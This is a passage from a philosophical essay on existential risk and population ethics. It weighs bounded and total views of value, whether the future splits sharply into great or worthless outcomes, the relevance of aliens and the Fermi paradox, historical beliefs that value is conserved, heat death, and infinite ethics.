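Perhaps nearly every surviving civilisation will be close to the best possible because value has an upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi write the simplest view of this kind as the total view with an extra step:

V = f(Σ w<sub>i</sub>)

Here Σ w<sub>i</sub> is everyone's total welfare, and f is a function that always rises as welfare rises but never passes a certain ceiling. One example is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which climbs steeply from 0 and then levels off just below 1. Suppose we count only the later lives in Flourishing, write T for their total welfare in billions, and set V = 100 × tanh(T/5,000):

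| Later lives at welfare 10 (billions) | Total welfare, T | V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 5,000 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 96 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | almost exactly 100 |

On this view, a future with ten times as many happy people as Flourishing would be only about 4% better. That fits some common intuitions. A future could have 100 billion people alive at any time, all free and wonderfully happy, on an Earth whose natural environment has recovered. Few people would give that up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of extinction.

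Dichotomy follows only if the ceiling is low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it, but high enough that we aren't near it already, since otherwise survival would add little. Bounded views also violate separability, the principle that the ranking of two options shouldn't depend on beings whom neither option affects. On these views, how much value a happy life adds depends on everyone else's total welfare, including that of people in ancient societies and of any aliens.

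Suffering is a more serious problem because there seems to be no limit to how bad things can get, even if there is a limit to how good they can get. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Our descendants could reach roughly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems. If a very good society around one star is close to the upper limit, and someone could turn all the other systems into hells, then the worst future is more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the best one is good. Anyone who put the chance of that worst future above 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> would have to conclude that humanity's survival was bad in expectation, which would not support maxipok.

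A reader of the summary doubted that there could be vast numbers of lives not worth living, because people who would rather be dead could end their lives. The reader made an exception for suffering that someone creates to threaten altruists. But the argument assumes that the victims can choose to die. Farm animals can't, and neither could digital minds whose owners had removed their ability to shut themselves down.

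#### Are the best things vastly better than the rest?

Dichotomy might still be true if the best use of resources is vastly better than almost anything else people are likely to do with them. MacAskill and Assadi call the most efficient good "valorium". For a hedonist, it might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. If valorium is thousands of times better than the alternatives, a civilisation achieves nearly all the value it could by filling space with it, and almost none by doing anything else.

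Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but this is a bad argument for that view, because what matters is how good the things people are likely to make would be. Similarly, car factories produce cars even though almost no possible arrangement of car parts is a car.

The evidence about pleasure is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky wrote something similar about his epileptic seizures. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But pleasure might work like sensations of light, sound and weight, which rise only with the logarithm of the stimulus, so that very strong stimuli don't feel proportionally stronger.

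Another test is a choice between two offers. The first is ten years as good as the best moments of your life. The second is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. If the best possible experience were more than a thousand times better than the best you have known, the second offer would be better on average. Most people would probably take the first, or at least hesitate. But we didn't evolve to be as happy as possible, so our imagination may be a poor guide to what other minds could feel. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic, which seems right.

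#### A universe in many hands

Even if valorium exists, different groups might control different parts of space. If a group that wants valorium controls 30% of the reachable universe and everyone else wastes their share, the future achieves about 30% of the value it could. Giving people with better values a little more influence before settlement begins, for example, could raise that figure slightly. This wouldn't prevent an existential catastrophe, but it could still do an enormous amount of good.

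One reader of *Against Maxipok* drew the opposite conclusion, that the important thing is to survive until space is divided. The reader argued that if it is divided among a vast number of groups, good and bad territories will average out, and most futures will be about equally valuable. This is a good point about differences that arise independently in each territory, but averaging won't remove a bad idea that most settlers bring with them from Earth.

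MacAskill and Assadi also argue from uncertainty. If we aren't sure whether futures divide sharply, we should mix a distribution with two peaks and one that is spread out, and the mixture will give some probability to the middle. Giving the theories with two peaks more weight because more is at stake if they are true would also mean favoring a theory on which the best things are 100,000 times better than the rest over one on which they are 1,000 times better, and so on without limit.

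Maxipok might also hold if Dichotomy were false, provided that the effects of everything except existential catastrophe faded over time. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this defends only a narrower rule, which is to prevent the extinction of the civilisation that humans began, if nothing else has lasting effects. An AI takeover wouldn't count as extinction in this sense even if it killed every human, because the AI would carry on the civilisation. MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that other effects would fade. An AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping copies of itself and checking them for changes, and the distances between stars might make a star system easy for its first settlers to defend. They think such a lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction.

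Another reader objected that the argument against maxipok attacked a stronger principle than Bostrom's, since he called maxipok at best a rule of thumb. The reader suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most events that could permanently move us away from the best futures would leave less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. If so, most of these events would be existential catastrophes, and maxipok would usually be a good rule to follow. The world government is an exception, but one exception doesn't refute a rule of thumb. How common exceptions are depends on how often a permanent change would destroy 5% of that value and how often it would destroy 95%, and there is very little evidence about that.

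### How narrow the target might be

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines how many of the futures in which we survive come close to the best. It sets the value of extinction at 0 and that of the best feasible future, which we would reach only if things went exceptionally well, at 1. It values other futures by comparing them with gambles between these two, the method used above for the paperclip machine, and calls any future above 0.5 "mostly great".

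Many mistakes could keep a rich and peaceful civilisation below 0.5. It might treat digital minds as property, or be wrong about what makes a life go well. If the value of the future is a product of several factors, as some versions of the fragility argument require, one bad mistake is enough to keep it below 0.5. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth averages 0.74, but the product is only about 0.07. If there are five factors and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the expected product is about 0.03.

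Forethought calls a moral view "fussy" if very few futures are mostly great by its standards, and "easygoing" if many are. The total view is fussy because a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value we could create with all the galaxies within reach. On this view, a mostly great future requires using most of those galaxies in nearly the best way.

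On many bounded views, a tiny proportion of suffering can remove much of the future's value, even though these views seem easier to satisfy. Suppose we cap the total good that humanity does and the total harm separately, with limits of equal size, and then add the results. Suppose also that a very good society around a single star gets at least halfway to the upper limit. By symmetry, an equally bad one gets at least halfway to the lower limit. So if our descendants fill 10<sup>22</sup> star systems with good lives and just one with misery, the total is at most half the upper limit, and the future isn't mostly great.

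We could subtract the harm from the good before applying the limit. That view is easygoing, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose a future contains a million galaxies of misery and just enough galaxies of happiness to cancel them out. Its total value is zero, the same as extinction. Adding one very good society around one more star would then make that future mostly great.

Forethought concludes that most plausible views are fussy. This is not enough to support Dichotomy, because a future that falls short of 0.5 need not be nearly worthless beside the best. It could be worth 0.4 or 0.04, and someone following maxipok would ignore the difference if neither future counted as an existential catastrophe.

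The conclusion also depends on how we combine moral views. Suppose we give equal weight to one unbounded view and two bounded ones, and that a very good society limited to our solar system is worth 0.0001 on the first and 0.8 on each of the others. The average is about 0.53, so the society counts as mostly great. But this assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. If it matters far more on the unbounded view, the average falls close to zero. Deciding how much more it matters is much like choosing an exchange rate between Ann's utility and the paperclip machine's.

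If most surviving futures do fall far short, improving them could matter more than preventing extinction. The essay illustrates this with a 20% risk of extinction and surviving futures that achieve only a tenth of what they could. On a scale from 0 to 100, the expected value is 8. Eliminating the risk would raise it to 10, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80. The second gain is 36 times as large, but it might be far harder to achieve, and most of it may be impossible for anyone to achieve.

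In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader compared society to a ship and asked why we should steer for a tiny island that we will probably miss, when we could improve the ship and look for better waters nearby. Moorhouse agreed that it would be a mistake to take a course just because it raised the chance of a great future, such as giving one person total power and hoping for the best. Moorhouse hoped that both approaches would usually lead to similar choices, since a dangerous concentration of power looks bad under either.

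Moorhouse also warned against treating a future as barren merely because it achieves a tiny fraction of what is possible. Its joys and discoveries would be "entirely real" and could far exceed all the good in human history so far. On the expected-value definition, ending up in such a future would be an existential catastrophe only if we had good reason to expect something much better.

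## Value elsewhere in the universe

A catastrophe could make humanity's whole future worthless and still leave plenty of value in the universe. For all value to end, as Kahane suggested it might, the catastrophe would have to kill Earth's animals as well as its people, and any machines it left behind would have to be unable to feel. Things without minds, such as canyons and abandoned paintings, would have to be worthless. Minds would also have to be absent from every other planet and never evolve on one later.

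### If we are alone

Kahane makes an argument he calls "embarrassingly simple": we have value, and if we are alone in the universe, nothing else does. The value of the whole universe would then be just the value of what happens on Earth. If we created a hell here, we would make the universe bad, and when life on Earth died out, that might be the end of value everywhere. Kahane's *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* quotes a similar suggestion from Parfit that if no one else in the universe is rational, we and our descendants may determine whether the universe's existence was a good thing overall.

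The first premise requires only that the suffering and death of great numbers of people and animals makes some difference to how good things are. Nihilists deny this because they think nothing matters, but on their view a catastrophe would not destroy any value. Pessimists can accept the premise, but they think life on Earth makes the universe worse, so they would consider the end of value a good thing.

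It is less clear whether "we" means humans or all life on Earth. The philosopher David Benatar objects that if being alone makes humans immensely important, it must do the same for toads. Kahane accepts this, and thinks that if life exists only on Earth, someone holding a toad should be amazed by it. To show that humans matter more than toads, he must also claim that human lives are much more valuable than other animals' lives, which most people believe. Even if that is true, human extinction wouldn't end all value as long as toads survived.

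Valuing unseen scenery is one way to reject the second premise, that nothing else has value. Another is to give final value to plants, or to the orderliness of the laws of nature, as some people do. Kahane doesn't try to refute these views. He says that an observer of the universe who studied its laws and treated sentient life as an afterthought would have strange priorities. That is a good defence of our importance, but it doesn't show that value would end with us, because we can be the most important thing in the universe without being the only good thing in it. If orderly laws have even a little final value, some value will remain after the last animal dies. If there is a perfectly good God, we were never the main source of value, and it will not end at all.

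### Importance and value

Kahane's argument is mostly about significance, or importance, which he distinguishes from value. A fatal accident may fill several pages of a local newspaper, get a footnote in a history of the county and not appear in a history of the country. The deaths are equally bad in each context, but the broader histories have more else to cover. In the later paper, Kahane says that a thing's importance within a domain, such as a career, a country or the universe, depends on how much difference it makes to the total value there, compared with other things. More important things deserve more attention.

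Kahane thinks the size of the universe is irrelevant to how important we are. Someone crying out in pain matters just as much in a vast empty hall as in a cupboard, and the hall would make a difference only if it were full of other people in pain. Many people, though, think the universe's size alone makes us unimportant. Peter Singer once wrote that astronomy forces us to admit that "our place in the universe is not particularly significant", a line he repeats in Project Syndicate's *The Hinge of History*. But he seems to agree with Kahane about the empty hall, because he has also said that if Earth is the only place with sentient beings, how well the universe has gone depends entirely on how well things have gone for them.

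Benatar and another critic, Nick Hughes, reply that to be important on a cosmic scale we would need effects on a cosmic scale, and nothing we do changes other galaxies. Kahane asks them to imagine a gadget that alters the orbits of distant, lifeless planets. It would give us enormous reach, but he doubts that using it would make anyone feel more important, since it would make nothing better or worse. He adds that a part can affect the value of a whole without affecting the other parts. A few weeks of agony at the end of a pleasant life make that life worse, though they change nothing that happened earlier.

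He is less convincing when he suggests that being alone would also make us more valuable, as an ancient statue is more precious if no others like it survive. Rarity might lead a collector to pay more for a statue, but the absence of aliens doesn't make a happy life any happier.

Benatar also points out that we could have more value than anything else in the universe without having much. The bowhead whale might live longer than any other animal in the universe, but its two centuries would still be short by cosmic standards. Kahane agrees, because importance depends on comparison. But someone who wants to know how bad our extinction would be also needs to know how much value we have.

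### The same loss in a crowded universe

Kahane writes that if the universe is full of intelligent life, our disappearance would be "no more than a sad footnote". Greaves argues that if life on Earth died out while an unrelated alien civilisation carried on elsewhere, this would still be an existential catastrophe, because she is concerned with "the absolute value loss" rather than "the proportion of value lost in some grand cosmic sense".

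Suppose 1,000,000 billion aliens will live at welfare 12, whatever happens on Earth. The table compares Flourishing and Extinction with and without the aliens. The totals are in billions and include the first 100 billion human lives.

| | No aliens | With aliens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total welfare, Flourishing | 10,500 | 12,010,500 |
| Total welfare, Extinction | 500 | 12,000,500 |
| Loss | 10,000 | 10,000 |
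| Loss as a share of the total | 95% | 0.08% |
| Average welfare, Flourishing | 9.5 | 11.997 |
| Average welfare, Extinction | 5 | 11.999 |

On the total view, the aliens make no difference to how bad it is to lose Flourishing. The share falls from 95% to 0.08%, but the same 1,000 billion good lives are missing.

The share of total value lost is also a poor guide to how bad a loss is on Earth. If explorers discovered a continent with eight billion people on it, each murder elsewhere would remove about half as large a share of the world's welfare as before, but would be just as bad. Kahane can accept this, since he thinks the value of a life doesn't depend on its surroundings. He claims that each thing deserves less attention when there is more to attend to. That is sensible advice for an observer who could save either us or the aliens and ought to save the aliens, but nobody on Earth has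 that choice. Aliens we can't help don't compete with us for anyone's effort, so their existence is no reason to put less effort into preventing our extinction.

For the same reason, it is hard to see why being alone in the universe should make our survival more urgent. Kahane thinks being alone would give our efforts to avert disaster "a cosmic urgency", on top of our selfish reasons for wanting to survive. One reader of Kahane's essay on aliens found this superfluous because the selfish reasons are already overwhelming. The reader added that astronomers will probably never be able to tell us that we are alone.

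On the average view, Extinction is a large loss if there are no aliens. If there are aliens, Extinction raises the average by about 0.002, because the lives in Flourishing are slightly worse than theirs. If the aliens had a welfare of 8, Extinction would lower the average by about 0.002. So someone who accepts the average view can't know whether to prevent our extinction without knowing whether welfare in distant galaxies is above or below 10.

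### Separability and bounded views

Under separability, the aliens shouldn't matter to the comparison, since neither option affects them. The total view satisfies this principle because the aliens add the same amount of value to both sides of every comparison. Critical-level views also satisfy it, but the average view violates it.

Bounded views, on which total value can't rise above a ceiling, violate it less obviously. When the results of two options are certain, a bounded version of the total view prefers the one with more welfare, regardless of what happens to the aliens. The violation appears when there is risk. Suppose a safe policy would lead to 500 billion later lives at welfare 10, while a risky one has a 60% chance of Flourishing and a 40% chance of Extinction. The expected total is 5,000 billion for the safe policy and 6,000 billion for the risky one, so the total view favours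 the risky one.

Now take a bounded view on which

V = 100 × T / (T + 5,000)

where T is total welfare in billions, leaving out the first 100 billion lives. The scores are:

| | No aliens | With aliens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe policy | 50 | 99.958368 |
| Risky policy | 40 | 99.958371 |

The safe policy is better if there are no aliens, because the first 500 billion lives add more value than the next 500 billion. If aliens exist, the risky policy is slightly better, although neither policy affects them.

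MacAskill and Assadi explain this kind of reversal in *Beyond Existential Risk*. If the universe already contains an enormous amount of welfare, anything we do changes the total only slightly. Over such a small range, the curve relating welfare to value on a bounded view is almost a straight line, which is equivalent to the total view on a different scale. They conclude that someone with a bounded view should act very much like someone with an unbounded one, though caring more about losses than gains. That would remove one attraction of bounded views, their caution about long shots.

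How far this is right depends on the shape of the curve. The tanh curve in the earlier discussion of bounded value, which also used a scale of 5,000, never becomes straight enough for the argument to hold. Far along the curve, each extra 5,000 units closes about 86% of the remaining gap to the ceiling, however small that gap has become. The safe policy closes that 86%, while the risky one closes about 98% if it succeeds but averages only 59%. The safe policy therefore stays better even with a million billion aliens in the background. MacAskill and Assadi's conclusion holds only if our effects are small compared with the stretch over which the curve bends.

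On the view in the table, losing Flourishing means losing about 67 points out of 100 if we are alone and about 0.00003 if we aren't. So if we aren't alone, someone who holds this view can agree with Kahane that extinction would be a footnote, in the sense that it would destroy very little value. But the value of everything else we might do with the future shrinks by a similar factor, so the existence of aliens would hardly change which of our problems was worst. It might change how those problems compare with, say, a duty to keep promises, if the weight of that duty doesn't depend on how much value there is elsewhere.

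### Would anyone take our place?

People sometimes find it comforting that others might carry on if we were gone. That thought bears on a Cold War dispute over whether Soviet rule would be worse than human extinction. Russell (1954), in *Man's Peril*, a BBC radio talk, urged listeners to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". By 1958 he was supporting the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which, according to *Quick and the Dead*, an editorial of the time, held that the West should risk temporary Soviet domination to avoid the annihilation of the human race. The American philosopher Sidney Hook disagreed. Russell recalls in *Trafalgar Square*, a chapter of his autobiography, that Hook thought Russian rule over the world so dreadful that human extinction would be better.

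The disagreement was partly about how long a tyranny would last. If it were permanent and bad enough, it would resemble Lasting Misery, and many people would prefer Extinction. If it were temporary, something like Flourishing might still follow, and choosing Extinction would prevent that.

If free beings lived on other planets, the survival of freedom there would be only limited comfort to someone considering Hook's choice, as a letter to The Spectator (1958) suggests. The letter answered a Mr Kristol, who had compared the annihilation of humanity to the death of an individual. It said that men had risked their lives in past wars partly to secure liberty or prosperity for their comrades and children, but that the victims of a nuclear war would have no comrades or children. It added that liberty and all other values "presuppose the existence of people". Aliens might count as people for this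 purpose, but they would not be the victims' comrades or children.

On the total view, aliens who would have existed anyway also don't make up for our loss. The million billion alien lives in the example exist in both futures. Others can replace us only if they live because we don't, for instance by settling galaxies that we would have settled. A new intelligent species might also evolve on Earth. There are perhaps a billion years left for that to happen, though nobody knows how likely it is.

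#### Estimates of how many there are

Researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations in our galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including how often stars form, what fraction of suitable planets develop life and how long a detectable civilisation lasts. Best guesses for each factor often produce a large number. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why, if there are so many civilisations, we have seen none of them.

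In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) trace the paradox to the use of single estimates for uncertain factors. Their example multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a star has a civilisation. If each factor is exactly 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations and would almost certainly not be empty. But suppose we know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2. The average for each is still 0.1, yet the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few small factors can make the product tiny.

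The real uncertainty is much greater, especially about how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues treat the rate at which life begins as uncertain by some 200 orders of magnitude. Their model gives a mean of 27 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy and a median of 0.32. It puts the chance that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe, before considering that we have found no sign of other civilisations. Including that evidence raises the chance to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. The failure to detect radio signals from nearby stars barely changes the odds. The highest figures come from the observation that apparently no one has settled our part of the galaxy.

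The exact percentages depend on judgement. When they drew each factor from other researchers' published guesses instead, the chances of being alone, before considering the silence, fell to 30% and 10%. A biologist who was confident that life starts easily would reject their wide range. But their main conclusion doesn't require much pessimism. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, uncertainty about the origin of life is enough to leave a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

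None of these figures is the chance that value exists only on Earth. The Drake equation counts civilisations that we could detect, and Bykvist's happy egrets would never build a radio. A planet could also develop life after ours has gone. And the observable universe is only part of the whole. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites a finding, with 99% confidence, that the universe is at least 7.7 times as large as the part we can observe, and mentions no proposed upper limit. A universe 7.7 times as large wouldn't change the odds much if life is as rare as the pessimistic end of the range suggests, but a large enough one would. (An infinite universe raises problems of its own.)

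#### Loud and quiet expansion

The economist Robin Hanson's model of alien expansion implies that galaxies we never reach may not stay empty. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) divides aliens into loud ones, who expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy, and quiet ones, who lack at least one of these traits. In the model, loud civilisations spread until they meet each other. Any civilisation that sees an empty sky, as we do, must therefore appear before they fill the universe, which would explain why we have appeared so early in its history.

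A more recent proposal, *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), accepts that civilisations visibly transforming whole galaxies are rare or absent, but points out that machines might spread less visibly. A survey of 100,000 galaxies, which Sandberg and colleagues cite, found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight, but it would have missed machines that used very little. If we could easily have missed such an expansion, the apparent absence of settlers is weaker evidence that we are alone than it looks, and the chance that we are should be nearer to the lower figures. Finding these machines would show that there was value elsewhere only if they, or someone living among them, could feel.

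### How far a catastrophe could spread

Even if other beings exist, most of them are probably too far away for us to harm. The expansion of space is accelerating, so a light signal sent from Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region within this limit the affectable universe. We can see much farther, out to 46.4 billion light years, because the light reaching us from those regions set out when everything was closer together.

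The affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can observe. If the whole universe is at least 7.7 times as large as the observable part, we can affect at most about 0.6% of it. Nothing launched from Earth could destroy value in the rest, even at the speed of light. The volume within reach is proportional to the cube of the speed, so at half the speed of light the number of reachable galaxies falls to about 2.5 billion, and at a tenth to 20 million.

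These limits depend on the standard cosmological model. Ord notes some evidence against the model, and says the limits would need to be recalculated if the universe's expansion turned out not to be accelerating.

About three galaxies pass out of reach every year. At that rate, a delay of 100 million years would reduce the number of reachable galaxies by only about 2%. If humans died out and another intelligent species evolved on Earth after that long, it could still reach nearly everything we could have reached. Human extinction might therefore only delay expansion to other galaxies, unless the same event ended all life on Earth.

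A reader of Kahane's essay wondered whether aliens beyond the cosmological horizon should affect our importance, since neither side can ever influence the other. Perhaps they shouldn't, if importance is meant to guide what we do. But their pain would be as bad as ours, and a claim about all the value in the universe has to include them. "All the value within our reach" would be a better description of what a disaster on Earth could destroy.

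Within that region, a machine civilisation from Earth might do more harm than our extinction would. In the original five futures, the paperclips were the only difference between Unfeeling Machines and Extinction, but aliens could create a second. Suppose that if nothing from Earth spreads into space, aliens will eventually settle half of the galaxies within our reach and live 500 billion lives there at welfare 10. Suppose also that they will settle none of them if humans or machines from Earth arrive first.

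| Future | Lives from Earth, total welfare (billions) | Alien lives within reach, total welfare (billions) | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flourishing | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Extinction | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Unfeeling Machines | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Extinction now loses half as much value as Unfeeling Machines, because the aliens replace some of the value we would have created. The machines can cause the extra loss by taking the space first, without attacking anyone, though they would also kill any aliens already living on planets they needed.

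The aliens' lives might instead be miserable, in which case the machines would prevent suffering by blocking them. Or the aliens might make much better use of the space than we would. If their 500 billion lives were at welfare 25, their total welfare would be 12,500 billion, more than that of all the later lives in Flourishing. A total utilitarian who knew this would want our descendants to leave that half of the galaxies to the aliens.

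## Arguments that value cannot be lost from the universe

Ranking Flourishing above Extinction assumes that events on Earth can change how much value there is in the universe. According to the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan, people assumed the opposite for most of Western history. They thought that a city could burn or a species could die out, but that nature or God kept the universe as a whole from becoming worse. Hardly anyone defends this view in its old form today, but one can still argue that nothing can take past goods away, or that the universe contains so much value that no disaster could reduce it.

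### A constant total

Aristotle thought that every art and science had probably "often been developed as far as possible" and then lost, and that this had happened infinitely often. If so, forgetting something is only a temporary misfortune, because someone will discover it again. Moynihan finds a general assumption behind this, that nothing possible remains unrealised for ever. An extinct species would therefore return, on Earth or somewhere else. So would every kind of virtue and achievement, and in the long run the total amount of good would stay the same.

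Augustine thought God guaranteed that value could not be lost from the universe. He compared the world to an oil press, which in Moynihan's reading separates good souls from bad ones whatever people do. Augustine accepted that the goodness of created things could grow or shrink, but he thought an unchanging good governed them all. In his view, people could ruin their own lives without putting the final justice of the universe at risk.

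The idea persisted after the invention of the telescope. Astronomers in the early 1600s saw spots on the sun, which suggested that suns decay and that whole solar systems might die. In 1686 the French writer Bernard Fontenelle replied that new stars take the place of the old ones, and concluded that no species could truly go extinct. Many others said the same about inhabited planets.

Replacement of this kind would make up for our loss if it happened, because Fontenelle's new stars would appear as a result of the old ones disappearing. Aliens who would have lived anyway don't make up for it. But nothing ensures that new stars will replace the old ones, or that they will have planets with people on them. A dying star may scatter material from which others form, but all of those might be lifeless.

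If God or nature kept the total value constant, no massacre or rescue would ever have changed how good the universe is. Few believers would accept that. They could say instead that God's own goodness can't be lost but the goodness of creatures can. That view is more plausible, but it allows that the end of humanity could be a great loss.

#### How the belief declined

Moynihan thinks the change came in the eighteenth century, when people began to see value as something they could make and destroy. Immanuel Kant wrote that life has only the value "which we ourselves give" it, and that without humans the whole of creation would be "a mere waste". In 1874 Henry Sidgwick called allowing human extinction "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian standpoint. Neither could rely on a new humanity arising to continue creating value.

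Historians disagree about parts of this story. Arthur Lovejoy, who in 1936 coined the term "principle of plenitude" for the idea that every possibility is realised, thought that Aristotle had rejected the idea, while Jaakko Hintikka later argued that he had accepted it. Émile Torres's *Human Extinction* (2023) dates the most important change to the middle of the nineteenth century, a hundred years later than Moynihan does. The claim that the ancients believed in a fixed amount of value is also partly Moynihan's own inference. Aristotle's remark about the arts and sciences doesn't imply a fixed total, because every discovery could return infinitely often in two different histories even if one had far more misery between the discoveries.

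The older way of thinking hasn't quite died out. In his 1958 dispute with Russell, Hook mocked the idea that we have duties to millions of souls waiting to be born. He wrote that he didn't believe in such souls, and that if there were any, they might "become embodied elsewhere". Moynihan replies that relying on other planets to realise what we throw away is much closer to theology than caring about our descendants is.

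#### Conservation of value

The Danish philosopher Harald Höffding held in *Religionsphilosophie* (1901) that all religions share a faith in the "conservation of value", even when their creeds don't mention it. He called this faith the axiom of religion and compared it to the conservation of energy in physics. His account may accurately describe what believers hope for, but it is not evidence that the hope is justified.

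The comparison with energy isn't very reassuring either. Since Rudolf Clausius introduced the idea of entropy in the 1860s, physicists have known that energy can become useless while its total amount stays the same. Clausius thought the universe was heading for "a state of unchanging death". If value were conserved only in the way energy is, its total could stay the same even if nothing good ever happened again.

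William James called Höffding "one of the wisest" living philosophers in his preface to the English translation of Höffding's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1905). Two years later, in *Pragmatism*, James considered a universe that runs down and leaves no trace or memory of anything people cared about. He thought this prospect was the real objection to materialism. He argued that if the world were ending this minute, it would make no difference whether God or blind matter had produced it, since its history would have been just as good either way. But if the world has a future, a believer can hope that God will remember our ideals and realise them elsewhere.

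James badly wanted that hope. But if a history is equally good whether or not God was behind it, perhaps it is also equally good whether or not anyone remembers it.

### What has happened stays good

Suppose two friends spend a happy afternoon by a river. Many years later, both are dead and nobody knows they ever met. It is still true that they had a happy afternoon, and nothing that happens later can make that false.

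The goodness of a past event seems just as permanent. Kahane points out that if a thing's value is intrinsic, it can't depend on whether or when humanity goes extinct. A pain is as bad as it feels, however long the universe lasts afterwards, and the same should hold for the pleasure of an afternoon by the river. Together, these claims give a simple argument that value can't be lost. Good things that have happened will always have happened and will always have been good, so the total value in the whole history of the universe can't fall just because they are over.

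But the argument applies only to value that already exists. In the five futures, no catastrophe can subtract the welfare of the first 100 billion lives, but one can prevent the later lives in Flourishing, whose value would then never exist. Similarly, it is terrible that a child who dies at nine didn't have eighty more years, even though nothing can undo the nine good years she had.

Later events may change some of the value of what has already happened. Kahane notes that some things are valuable for their own sake partly because of how they relate to other things. Kaczmarek and Beard argue that extinction might make earlier generations' sacrifices less worthwhile. But extinction couldn't affect any pleasure those people felt, and Kahane thinks that the clearest examples of value, such as the badness of pain, don't depend on later events.

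Past suffering is permanent too. If Lasting Misery came about, it would add −5,000 billion units to history. Later happiness might outweigh that suffering but couldn't remove it.

### Why the end of all life is not an early end

If Clausius was right, the universe will eventually reach heat death, a state in which everything is at the same temperature, no useful energy is left, and nothing can live. One could argue that human extinction this century would make no difference in the end, since the universe will become lifeless whatever we do.

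The table shows what this leaves out. The figures are in billions, include the first 100 billion lives and ignore aliens.

| Future | Welfare at the heat death | Welfare over the whole of history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flourishing | 0 | 10,500 |
| Extinction | 0 | 500 |
| Lasting Misery | 0 | −4,500 |

The permanence of the past explains why good lives still count after everything has ended. A life of joy was better than a life of torture, even once both are long over. Someone who looked only at the last moment would miss this difference and have to say that all three futures were equally good.

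An early end is a loss because something better could have followed. If nobody can prevent the heat death, history could not have lasted any longer, so the heat death doesn't deprive us of anything we could have had. This is why Bostrom's definition includes the word "premature". If someone discovered how to postpone the heat death, failing to do so might be a loss too.

How much an early end would destroy depends partly on how long we could otherwise have lasted. In 1929 the physicist James Jeans estimated that Earth would remain habitable for about a trillion years. He let the thickness of a postage stamp represent 5,000 years of civilisation, which makes the years to come a pile of 200 million stamps, higher than Mont Blanc. Even if Earth has only a billion years left, the pile would contain 200,000 stamps. Extinction now would remove nearly all of them, while the heat death would come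 too late to remove any.

Moynihan thinks our efforts matter because the supply of useful energy is limited. If energy and value were eternal and unlimited, he says, our actions would be trivial. This seems to overstate the importance of scarcity. A person with an endless supply of food still does some good by feeding a hungry child. But the worry that individual acts become trivial when the good in the universe is unlimited also has a mathematical form, which is harder to answer.

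### An infinite total

According to current physics, as Wilkinson, in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, reports, the universe is probably infinitely large and will contain infinitely many events that matter morally. Suppose it contains infinitely many inhabited planets, each worth 1. We number them and then destroy life on planet 1, so that its value falls to 0. The totals are:

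Before: 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

After: 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

If the value of the universe is the total value in it, and that total is infinite with or without planet 1, then the universe is no worse without planet 1. By the same reasoning, losing Earth would make no difference. Nick Bostrom's paper "Infinite Ethics" (2011) examines this problem for theories that add up value. We seem able to change only a finite amount of value, and no finite change affects an infinite total, so these theories appear to imply that it never matters what we do. Bostrom called this implication infinitarian paralysis.

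We should be suspicious of the premises of an argument this strong. Destroying every second planet would also leave the total at infinity, and so would doubling the value of every planet. If some planets are bad, there may be no total at all. In an example from *On infinite ethics* (Carlsmith 2022), infinitely many people have a welfare of +2 and infinitely many have a welfare of −1. The running total depends on the order in which we add the same people. If we add one person of each kind at a time, it rises without limit. If we add three unhappy people for every happy one, it falls without limit, and if we add two, it cycles between 0 and 2.

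We could reply that the universe is probably finite. But it would be strange to rely on this, since discovering that the universe is infinite might then show that a genocide had done no harm. We could also give each planet a weight, such as 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the second and 1/8 for the third. If every planet is worth 1, the weighted total is finite, but life on planet 1 accounts for half of it and life on planet 20 for about a millionth, even though the people on both are equally happy.

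A better reply, which also works for a universe full of aliens, is to measure the loss itself, not its share of the total. Planet 1 has lost 1 unit of value and the other planets have lost nothing, so the universe is worse by 1 unit. Carlsmith's slogan for this is "Size of drop, not size of bucket." This reply is enough to answer the argument when only one planet loses value.

Carlsmith thinks our choices might involve infinitely many places at once. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many people very like you, who face very similar decisions. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose whichever act would be the best news. Your giving to charity would be evidence that all those people give too, so on this theory you should treat it as saving infinitely many lives. Similarly, if our civilisation destroyed itself through carelessness, that would be bad news about infinitely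 many other civilisations. To say how bad, we need a way to compare outcomes that differ everywhere.

#### Comparing planet by planet

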